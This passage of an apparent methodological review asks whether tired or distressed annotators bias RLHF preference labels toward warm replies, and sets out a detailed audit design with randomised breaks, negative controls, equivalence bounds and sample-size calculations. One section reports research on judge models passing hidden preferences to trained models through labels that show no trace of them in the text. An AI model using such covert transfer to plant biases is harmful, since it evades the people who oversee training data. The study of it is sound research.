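Most of the better evidence on fatigue is closer to the first two rows. The Swedish nurses' urgency ratings differed by a d of 0.05 between the start and end of a shift, with the upper end of the interval at about 0.10, and the three large replications of ego depletion gave a combined d of about 0.07. The assumed shifts are therefore two to seven times as large as these effects. The 2025 experiments with more than half an hour of hard effort found a d of about 0.33, close to the last row. But they measured how well people held back a key press, and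 getting worse at that doesn't necessarily make people favour warm replies.

Distress may act differently from fatigue, and no study estimates how much it shifts preferences. The fatigue results therefore cannot rule out a shift of 10 or 15 points from distress.

Differences between people make the larger shifts harder to believe, though. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) recommends asking what an average effect would imply for the people who make up the average. In its example, a reported 42% average increase in earnings, if many people gained almost nothing, others must have gained 100% or more. Similarly, if only a quarter of strained annotators react to the strain, an average shift of 10 points would require those who react to go from choosing the warm reply 50% of the time to 90%. An average shift of 15 points would be impossible, since they would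 have to choose it 110% of the time.

Strain is also only one of many passing influences on a label. *The piranha problem* (2021) argues that many incidental causes cannot all have large effects, because together they would make people's behaviour highly unstable. If ten unrelated influences, such as the weather or a bad night's sleep, each moved an annotator's choices up or down by 15 points, their combined effect would typically be close to 50 points. At two points each, it would be about six. One influence could still be unusually powerful, but anyone who claims that distress is should explain why it matters so much more than the rest.

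### Errors, favoured sides and favoured replies

The calculations so far assume that strain makes annotators prefer a particular kind of reply. If they only become careless, or choose the reply on the left more often, the effect on the model is different. In this table, strained annotators again supply a fifth of the labels, and the figures are the percentage of all choices that went to the warm reply.

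| What strained annotators do | Rested annotators choose warm 50% of the time | Rested annotators choose warm 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | 50% | 74% |
| Always choose the left side, with the sides shuffled | 50% | 74% |
| Choose the warm reply 15 points more often | 53% | 83% |

When random answers lower the share from 80% to 74%, the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, so the trained model favours the better reply less strongly. Carelessness could still change the balance between two qualities. If tired annotators guess about facts they would have to check but can still judge tone at a glance, accuracy will count for less relative to tone. The model might then become more polished and less accurate, even though no annotator valued polish more than before.

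A habit of choosing the left-hand reply has the same effect as random guessing only if the platform shuffles the sides. If one model's replies always appeared on the left, and annotators chose the left-hand reply out of habit for a fifth of the labels, that model would appear to beat an equally good one by 60% to 40%.

Strain among annotators shifts the model in a new direction only if it makes them favor a particular kind of reply, even through a shortcut such as picking the longer one. Researchers testing the annotator-state hypothesis therefore need to record which kinds of reply people choose when strained, as well as how many mistakes they make.

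### Can a model's replies reveal the bias?

Outsiders rarely have access to annotators' records, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for traces of strain in what models write. They call the pattern they expect "survival level emotional authenticity". On prompts about distress, an affected model would validate the user immediately and delay advice, as strained annotators supposedly prefer, and would also mirror the user's emotional language. On neutral prompts, it would answer much like other models.

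They make five predictions:

1. Annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with their total exposure to distressing content.
2. The pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Models trained with different annotators under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma and become more alike on neutral ones.
4. On distress prompts, affected models offer more validation for each piece of advice or redirection.
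5. On borderline safety prompts, such as hints of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards emotional support over a standard refusal.

The first prediction is about annotators' choices, and testing it requires data that companies keep private. The others are about models' replies. For example, the fourth uses the ratio (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of sentences that validate the user's feelings and R is the number that redirect the user towards coping strategies, resources or solutions. A reply with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5, while a reply with two of each scores 1.

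The proposed audit would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times. Software would then measure features such as the density of validating phrases, the number of hedges and how soon validation appears. For the trauma and loneliness prompts, the researchers would compare the models with human replies from peer-support forums. They warn that these forums often have strong norms of validation, which could hide excessive validation by a model, and suggest adding replies written to clinical standards.

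Their comparison for the second prediction is weak. They contrast extra warmth on distress prompts with a model that has become equally warm on every kind of prompt, but ordinary tact also varies with the subject. A rested annotator may well want sympathy in a reply about bereavement and none in a reply about tax, and a developer might deliberately train for the same difference. That pattern would rule out uniform warmth, but not these explanations.

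The audit could also miss a real effect. For the pilot, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk require the difference between models to exceed a d of 0.3, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of a yes-or-no feature by 1.7. Suppose someone used that threshold to compare an unaffected model with one for which strained annotators supplied a fifth of the labels. With λ = 0.1, the ideal formula implies that strain would have to shift those annotators' choices by about 7 points to reach the threshold. With λ = 1, the required shift would be 66 points, which is impossible if their choices started out evenly split. A negative result could therefore mean either that annotators were unaffected or that training changed the model too little for the effect to show.

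The planned pilot would test the measuring tools on three successive versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, taken after training on example answers, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. It would first check whether the features can be measured reliably, then whether they occur together as predicted, and finally whether they distinguish distress prompts from neutral ones and the model versions from each other.

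*Tulu 3* describes DPO data in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preference labels. GPT-4o rated four replies to each prompt for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The preferred reply was the one with the highest average rating, and the rejected reply was drawn at random from those with lower averages. If the pattern grew stronger after DPO, tired or distressed annotators could not have directly caused the increase.

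Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a positive result would not identify annotator state as the cause. The versions differ in their data, their training objectives and how much they have learned from preferences. Commercial models can also differ in design, system prompts or later safety training. Juzek and Ward faced a similar problem when they reasoned from a model's vocabulary back to the people who had rated its answers. Even if raters favour certain words, the reason could be their age, their dialect or a habit of skimming unfamiliar text. To connect a model's replies to annotators' state, researchers would need records of the annotators or an experiment that varied their conditions.

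### Model judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, as in *Tulu 3*. A model judge does not get tired, but it can still favor warm replies, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that their equations apply to a preference shift from any source. If one model supplies all the labels, *f* is 1. A 3-point shift then creates the same reward bonus as a 15-point shift in a fifth of human annotators. If the judge learned its preferences from strained people, their influence could reach a new model that no annotator had rated.

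Ordinary performance tests may not reveal such a lean. *Tulu 3* compared models trained on labels from five different judges, and their average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. Most of the tests measured things like knowledge, mathematics and coding, so two models could score almost the same and still respond very differently to someone in distress.

In experiments, a judge model has passed on a preference to the model trained on its labels, even though the preference was invisible in the labelled text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral model write sequences of numbers and used a second copy of it, told to love a particular animal, as the judge. For each prompt, the researchers labelled as preferred the sequence for which the probability assigned by the judge rose most, or fell least, when it had this instruction instead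 of a neutral one. Training on the labels made the first model more likely to name that animal as its favourite, and reversing the labels made it less likely. A second round of training sometimes strengthened the effect, but the results varied between animals and were weakest for pandas.

The labels depended only on the difference that the instruction made, so they isolated the judge's bias from everything else it would normally respond to. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a judge's full scores instead. It tested 48 combinations of model, animals and type of text, and found clear evidence of transfer in 17. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and the models seldom changed which animal they named. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different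 favourite animals, the transfer disappeared in both of the cases they tried, which is good evidence that the judge's bias caused it.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, but that result concerns preferences hidden in meaningless syllables and numbers. A judge that favours warm replies can reward warmth visible in the text, so choosing a judge from another family would probably offer little protection.

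## What would a credible audit of annotator state need?

Nobody can tell from a model's replies whether its annotators were tired or distressed, so an audit of annotator state has to begin with the annotators. The disputes over judges, nurses and ego depletion exposed the main ways such a study can fail. Cases may not arrive in random order, sessions may end at convenient moments, the task meant to tire people may not tire them, or researchers may choose their comparison after seeing the results. A company that runs its annotation through software can prevent most of these failures cheaply if it plans for them before labelling starts.

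### The quantity to estimate

The audit should estimate how much the label for the same pair of responses changes when only the annotator's state differs. For pairs with one warm and one brisk reply, this is

*Δ = P(chooses the warm reply when strained) − P(chooses the warm reply when rested)*

averaged over the same annotators and the same pairs. If people choose the warm reply 50% of the time when rested and 53% when strained, Δ is 3 percentage points. A comparison of early and late labels usually measures something else, because the items, the time of day and the people still working can all change along with the annotators' state.

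Researchers can randomise breaks but not tiredness, so an experiment measures the effect of a working condition. A break might change labels because it rests annotators, relieves boredom or lets them discuss the task with a colleague. A developer who only wants to choose a schedule doesn't need to know which explanation is right. Anyone who attributes the change to fatigue also has to show that the break made annotators less tired and that the other explanations are unlikely.

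### An experiment with randomly timed breaks

Suppose each annotator does four sessions on different days. In each session, they compare 75 pairs of replies, at about three minutes a pair, with one 20-minute break. Software randomly assigns the break to come after pair 25 in two of the sessions and after pair 50 in the other two. Researchers then compare the labels for pairs 26 to 50, when some annotators have recently rested and others have worked for more than an hour without a break.

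Annotators who choose their own breaks may stop when the work gets difficult, and their labels before and after a break would then differ because of the difficulty. Scheduling breaks at random times prevents this. To study a whole working day, a vendor could randomly assign annotators to morning or afternoon starts and compare the two groups in the hours when they overlap.

The software should also randomize the order of the pairs separately for each annotator, randomize which reply appears on the left, and log both. This prevents the kind of order confound that critics found in the parole hearings. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) gives the same advice about item order, and recommends recording how long each item takes, how often people revise their answers and how confident they are.

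A session should end after a fixed number of pairs, or after a random number that the annotator doesn't know in advance. A time limit would recreate the selective dropout in Glöckner's simulation, because long items would not fit into the last few minutes. A random number also stops annotators from speeding up when they know the session is about to end.

Annotators must still be free to skip a pair or leave, so the platform has to log every pair it showed. If strained annotators leave 5% of their pairs unlabelled, anywhere from none to all of those missing choices might have gone to the warm reply. Their true share of warm choices could then lie anywhere in a range of five percentage points, which is wider than the three-point effect the audit is meant to detect. Other annotators should therefore label the skipped pairs.

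**Hidden repeats.** Some pairs should appear twice to the same person, once in each condition, with the sides swapped. People often change their minds anyway, which complicates the comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply only 68% of the time. Where they had originally called one reply slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. Answers are steadier on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale when they saw the pair again in reverse order.

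If annotators change about a third of their choices on repeated pairs even without strain, an audit needs many repeats to detect a shift towards the warm reply under strain. Out of 1,000 repeated pairs, 320 choices would change. With a three-point shift, about 175 of those would move towards the warm reply and 145 away from it, a gap that chance could easily produce. Detecting that shift with 80% power would take about 2,800 repeats, compared with the 80 per annotator in the study of annoying phrases.

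An audit should sample pairs from real annotation work and report the results separately for close and easy pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences when testing models. That may suit its purpose, but an audit that did the same could miss a mild shift in taste, which will show up mainly in close calls. An audit made up entirely of close calls would exaggerate the effect on an ordinary dataset.

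A credible audit needs a direct measure of annotators' state. The first large replication of ego depletion used a task that left people hardly more tired than the control group, so its result was weak evidence about tired people. To avoid this problem, the audit should ask annotators how tired they are just before pair 26, and perhaps give them a short reaction test. If it asked afterwards, a bad session could affect the answer. Long runs of identical labels, which *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* treats as a symptom of fatigue, cannot serve as the measure because they are part of the behaviour the audit is meant to explain.

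Asking annotators how tired they are can affect their labels. Andersson and colleagues decided against questioning the nurses partly because they worried that people would respond to what the researchers seemed to expect. An annotation platform could ask a random half of its annotators and check whether their labels differ from the other half's.

**Outcomes that state cannot affect.** Epidemiologists often repeat an analysis with a *negative control*, an outcome that the suspected cause could not have influenced. If an effect still appears, something is wrong with the study. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) say that the suspected cause must not affect the negative control, and that the control must be open to the same sources of bias as the real outcome. They also advise researchers to define in advance what counts as a null result.

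The first 25 pairs of each session are a good negative control because neither group has had the break yet. If the groups' labels already differ by more than chance would allow, something went wrong with the random assignment. As a second control, rested annotators can relabel the pairs that strained annotators completed, since one person's tiredness cannot change another person's choice. If the rested annotators also choose the warm reply more often on those pairs, the strained annotators probably completed an unusual selection of pairs.

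A few pairs with two identical replies, like those in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, also help separate carelessness from a change in taste, because a preference for the left-hand copy must come from habit. None of these checks is conclusive. *Negative controls* warns that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out and make a flawed study look sound.

### Studying distress without causing it

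An audit can safely randomise when annotators take breaks, but randomly assigning them to read about abuse can harm them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing annotators' choices under neutral conditions and induced stress, and say that such studies need ethical review because they could retraumatise people. Eckman and colleagues point out that labellers are usually workers, not research subjects, but that a study of their behaviour or bias clearly makes them subjects. An employer's audit of its own annotators therefore needs the same protections as a psychology experiment.

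Researchers who work with toxic text already use some of these protections. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) reports two ethics approvals and signed consent from the four temporary workers who labelled the data. *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, was labelled by annotators who saw no more than 50 items a day and had a daily 15-minute well-being session. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends daily limits, a clear opt-out, mental health resources, and spreading difficult material across a team. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has established that 50 items a day is safe.

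Consent is harder to obtain fairly when the researcher is also the employer. Annotators who refuse must not lose pay or future assignments, and supervisors should never see an individual's distress score. An outside research group could hold those records.

Researchers can also study distress by relieving it. Suppose a vendor plans to move 100 people off a queue of self-harm conversations but can retrain only 25 a month. Deciding who goes first by lottery is fair and also creates a randomised experiment. Each month, researchers can give the same preference task to those who have moved and those who are still waiting. Nobody sees more distressing material than they otherwise would. However, distress can outlast the work that caused it. If the two groups make similar choices after a month, the annotators who moved may not have recovered yet, which is another reason to measure their distress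 directly.

An even lighter method uses chance differences in ordinary work. In a shuffled queue, one annotator may get six distressing conversations among the last 20 while another gets one. Researchers can compare how the two label the same neutral pair of replies soon afterwards. This adds no exposure to distressing material, but it tests only short-lived effects. It also needs some neutral items between the distressing conversations and the compared pair, since a reply may seem warmer because the previous ones were cold.

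Labels from an experiment on annotators' state should stay out of the product until researchers know how the experiment affected the labels. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) invited people to talk about their own experiences, including marginalisation, before they judged potentially hateful posts. The paper warns that a method that reliably shifts judgments of harm could be used to manufacture whatever labels someone wanted. A company that learned which schedule produced the most lenient safety labels would likewise be tempted to use that schedule to get the labels it wanted.

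### A plan that the results cannot change

Fatigue can take many forms, so a researcher who looks for it without a plan will probably find something. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives examples from 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 images. One of them was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much worse. Another improved at first, stayed accurate for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked these people as clear examples of drift, which suited a study of how software could adapt to it. An auditor who chose annotators or time windows the same way could support almost any theory of fatigue.

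An audit needs one main outcome and one predicted direction. Here the outcome is how often annotators choose the warmer reply in pairs 26 to 50, and the prediction is that this share rises under strain. Independent raters should decide beforehand which reply in each pair is warmer. The researchers can also examine length, agreement and speed, but they should label those results as exploratory. If tired annotators prefer brisk replies, the finding may be worth another study, but it does not support the original hypothesis.

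The rules for excluding data also have to be exact. Andersson and colleagues, for example, left out nurses who took fewer than 12 calls in a shift, and admitted that some of their cut-offs were arbitrary. The choice between 12 and 13 hardly matters, as long as it is fixed before anyone sees how it affects the results.

Researchers need some data to set these rules, and they must not reuse it for the test. An outside body could hold the remaining labels until the plan is final, as the keeper of the Swedish call records did. The public record should contain what medical researchers should report under *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*: the registration, the full protocol and analysis plan, the ethics review, the funding, and where to find the data and code.

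With enough labels, even a shift of a tenth of a percentage point becomes statistically significant, so the plan should state the smallest shift worth acting on. A developer can work this out from the smallest change in the model that matters. Suppose a third of the labels come from strained annotators, and training is fairly strong (λ = 0.1 in the formula from the previous section). A three-point shift among those annotators then moves the overall share of warm choices by one point, which, under the ideal formula, multiplies the odds of a warm reply by about 1.5. If the developer regards that as the smallest change that matters, the smallest shift worth acting on is three points.

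With the same number, an audit can also conclude that there is no meaningful effect. A non-significant result is not enough to show this, because a small study will usually produce one whether or not there is an effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends testing whether the data rule out effects beyond a chosen bound in either direction. Researchers do this by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds, here −3 and 3 points.

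Four results are possible. An interval from −1 to 2 points rules out a shift large enough to matter. An interval from 4 to 8 indicates a large, real shift, while one from 0.5 to 2.5 indicates a real shift too small to act on. An interval from −1 to 5 leaves the question unsettled, and the researchers should say so.

By this standard, the study of Swedish nurses ruled out effects as large as the one it was designed to detect, a clearer result than its Bayes factors provided.

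Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical reason for a particular bound can use the smallest effect their sample lets them detect. That is reasonable for a psychologist with a fixed budget, but a poor rule for a company auditing itself, because a smaller audit would have a wider bound and be easier to pass. With 100 independent labels per group, the bound would be about 21 percentage points, so the company could report "no meaningful effect" after missing a shift big enough to transform its model.

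### How many labels and annotators

The number of independent labels needed in each group to detect a difference between two shares, *p₁* and *p₂*, is approximately

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. For shares of 50% and 53%, *n* is about 4,350.

Labels from one person are not independent, though. Someone who likes warm replies will tend to choose them again and again, so 50 labels from that person contain less information about annotators in general than one label from each of 50 people. The *design effect* measures the loss:

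*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of labels per annotator and *ρ* is the correlation between two labels from the same annotator. With 50 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so the audit needs about 15,000 labels from 300 annotators in each group, or 600 annotators in all. A correlation of 0.05 is plausible. Andersson and colleagues assumed it when planning their study, and later found correlations of about 0.06 for urgency and between 0.003 and 0.02 for nurses' usual ratings.

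Having each annotator work in both conditions reduces these numbers, because someone who always likes warm replies raises both shares equally. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain the calculation for hospital trials in which each intensive care unit tries two treatments in turn. An annotator plays the part of the unit, and labels take the place of patients. The design effect becomes

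*1 + (m − 1) × ρ − m × η*

where *m* is now the number of labels per annotator in each condition and *η* is the correlation between labels that the same person gives in different conditions. If people's tastes are perfectly steady, *η* equals *ρ* and the saving is greatest. If tastes vary from day to day, or strain affects some people more than others, *η* is smaller. Arnup and colleagues mention two rules of thumb, setting *η* at 0.8 or at half of *ρ*. With 50 labels in each condition, the first gives a design effect of 1.45 and the second 2.2.

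The table uses the more cautious rule and includes a small correction Arnup and colleagues add for studies with few clusters. The starting share is 50% throughout.

| Shift to detect | Independent labels per group | Total annotators, each in one condition (50 labels) | Total annotators, each in both conditions (50 + 50 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,350 | 600 | 195 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 220 | 70 |
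| 10 points | 385 | 55 | 20 |
| 15 points | 167 | 25 | 10 |

Ruling out a meaningful effect takes slightly more data than detecting one. With bounds of three points and a true effect of zero, the audit would need about 210 annotators, each working in both conditions. The four-session experiment produces the required 50 labels per condition from each annotator, and the 2,800 hidden repeats come to 13 or 14 per person.

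The last two rows cover the shifts that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assume in their examples. If breaks or the length of work periods caused shifts that large, a single vendor could detect them with 20 annotators or fewer in less than a month. A study that small would be a useful first step, but it could not rule out a smaller shift.

### Why more vendors help more than more labels

Annotators at the same vendor may also resemble each other, because they share training, quotas and managers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with one label each and a correlation of 0.1 within a group. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. They chose 0.1 for illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among annotators who produce preference labels.

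Hiring more people at the same five vendors would hardly help. Ten times as many annotators would raise the effective sample size from 48 to just under 50, the limit for five vendors at this correlation. Adding five more vendors of the same size would instead double the original 48 to 96.

This makes it almost hopeless to compare strained vendors with rested ones. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) show that a trial is feasible only if the number of clusters in each group exceeds the number of independent observations needed, multiplied by the correlation. Detecting a three-point shift would therefore take more than 435 vendors per group (4,350 × 0.1). *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* shows that larger effects can also be out of reach. With five clusters per group, no number of participants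 gives 80% power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations if the correlation is above 0.079.

The audit can avoid most of this problem by randomising breaks within each vendor. If a vendor's staff all lean towards warm replies, that tendency then affects both conditions equally. Several vendors should still run the same protocol and pool all their results, as the laboratories did in the ego depletion replications, because an effect found at only one vendor might depend on that vendor's training or on an unusually tiring project.

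Some conditions, such as pay rates or a daily quota, apply to everyone at a vendor. A quota is hard to change for only half of a team, so whole vendors would have to switch between two quotas in a random order. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that this design is most efficient when it follows the same people through both periods. Even so, under Arnup and colleagues' basic formula, with a correlation of 0.1 within a period and 0.08 between periods, detecting a three-point shift would require about 90 vendors, however many labels each one supplied. Detecting a 10-point shift would require about 10 vendors. If shared conditions cause only small shifts, an audit may never detect them.

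### When an experiment isn't possible

The best alternative is to copy the Swedish nurses' overlapping shifts, so that annotators early and late in their shifts work on the same randomly assigned queue at the same hour. Most annotators should appear in both groups on different days, so that the analysis can adjust for each person's usual choices. Even then, the groups could still differ because people on early shifts had slept worse, or because managers gave late starts to people who were already exhausted.

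Such an audit also needs a lot of data, because rules as strict as those in the Swedish study would cut a million labels to about 40,000. Outsiders usually can't attempt one, because widely used preference datasets lack repeated items and timing information, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes. The companies that collected the labels may have kept those records.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looser checks for existing data. They would estimate recent exposure from the share of an annotator's latest prompts that were sensitive, and look for changes in labels over a session or around events such as the release of new guidelines. They think a drift in labels supports the hypothesis if it remains after researchers control for the topic, the model version and the guidelines. But a topic tag is a crude control, as was the record of whether a prisoner had a lawyer in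 the parole data. These checks help researchers decide where to run an experiment, and a drift that disappears under simple controls probably isn't worth testing this way.

### From labels to a trained model

Even a clear shift in labels might disappear during training. To test this, researchers can take pairs labeled by both a strained and a rested annotator and train separate reward models on the two sets of labels, keeping everything else identical. An experiment with 210 annotators would produce about 10,500 labels in each condition. That is a realistic amount of training data, since HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public human preference datasets that *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* examines, have about 7,000 and 22,000 pairs.

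Models start from random values and see the data in random order, so researchers need to train many models on each set of labels. But repeated runs cannot correct for an unlucky choice of annotators. If three people who strongly prefer warm replies happened to supply more of the strained labels, all 20 models trained on those labels would learn that preference. To allow for this, researchers should also mix the strained and rested labels, split them at random into two new sets, train models on each, and repeat the process many times. The differences between models trained on these mixed sets show how much two groups of models can differ when annotator state plays no part. Only a larger difference between the models trained on strained labels and those trained on rested labels would be evidence of an effect.

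The test of the reward models should isolate warmth, and the study of "rather than" offers a good method. In that study, reward models scored a sentence with the phrase, without it, and with a neutral clause of about the same length in its place. Auditors could add "That sounds exhausting" to a reply and compare its score with that of the same reply plus a neutral sentence of equal length. Without the neutral sentence, a preference for longer replies could be mistaken for a preference for sympathy. If the share of labels favoring the warm reply rose from 50% to 53%, its average reward should rise by about 0.12.

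Researchers also have to test whether a difference between reward models changes what a chatbot writes. This means using the reward models to train copies of a language model, again with repeated runs, and having people rate the warmth of the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. One version should use strained annotators for only a fifth of the labels, since they are not likely to have supplied all the labels in any real dataset. An effect in one small open model would show that annotator state can change a model's behaviour, but not that it changed any particular commercial model, because later stages of training could have strengthened or removed the effect.

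### Which evidence supports which claim

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Surveys or clinical assessments find strain among annotators | Annotators are suffering and need better conditions |
| A model's replies are unusually warm on distressing topics | The model has this style, for unknown reasons |
| Labels differ between early and late items | Labels vary with time |
| Hidden repeats in random order change mostly in one direction | The same people's choices shift in that direction, for unknown reasons |
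| Annotators early and late in their shifts choose differently on the same queue at the same hour | Long hours probably shift labels |
| A preregistered experiment randomises breaks or exposure and confirms a change in state | That working condition shifts labels at that vendor, probably through the annotators' state |
| Several vendors run the same experiment and find a similar shift | The shift is common among vendors of that kind |
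| The pooled interval lies within bounds set in advance | Any shift is too small to matter under the conditions tested |
| Reward models trained on strained and rested labels differ more than models trained on random splits | The shift can survive in a reward model |
| Language models trained with those reward models write different replies | Annotator state can change a model's behaviour under that kind of training |
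| A developer repeats the last test with its own annotators' records and its full training process | Annotator state contributed to that model's behaviour |

The evidence in earlier rows is still needed even with evidence from later ones. An experiment on language models would mean little if the annotators it treated as strained had not been strained.

### Is this standard too costly?

A critic might say that people in crisis are already talking to chatbots, and that waiting for trials at several vendors puts them at risk while researchers argue over intervals. The cost of the labels is a weak reason to wait. In the experiment with 210 annotators, each person labels 300 pairs, for a total of 63,000 pairs and about 3,150 hours. At $15 an hour, the annotators' rate in *Directed Social Regard*, wages would be about $47,000 before the vendor's fees. Meta collected more than 15 times as many comparisons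 for Llama 2. The developer would also need to do much of the audit's work anyway, and shuffling a queue or logging skipped items costs almost nothing. Repeatedly training language models would cost more, but there is no reason to attempt it until the labels show a shift.

The critic is right that some decisions shouldn't wait. The work's effects on annotators justify breaks, limits on exposure and access to counselling. Andersson and colleagues, who found no effect of fatigue on nurses' decisions, still accept that there may be good reasons to relieve it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise say that data quality adds to the ethical argument for better conditions but does not replace it. Replacing it would be dangerous, because if support for workers depended on proof that their distress harms the product, a well-run audit that found no meaningful effect would become an argument for cutting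 that support.

Developers can also protect users without knowing what caused a problem. If a chatbot validates a suicidal user's hopelessness and never suggests getting help, its developer can measure that behaviour, write better guidelines and retrain the model. Knowing whether the cause was tired annotators, distressed annotators or a deliberate choice of style is mainly useful for preventing the next case.

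Precaution can justify these actions because they are worthwhile even if the hypothesis is false. But the claim that annotators' distress caused a particular model's behavior needs evidence, because the possible harm to users has no bearing on whether it is true. Making that claim without evidence could also hurt the annotators. A developer who believed it might discard the labels of anyone who reported distress, or replace those people with a model judge with its own biases. Annotators who expected to lose work would then hide how they felt, and later audits would lose their direct measure of state.
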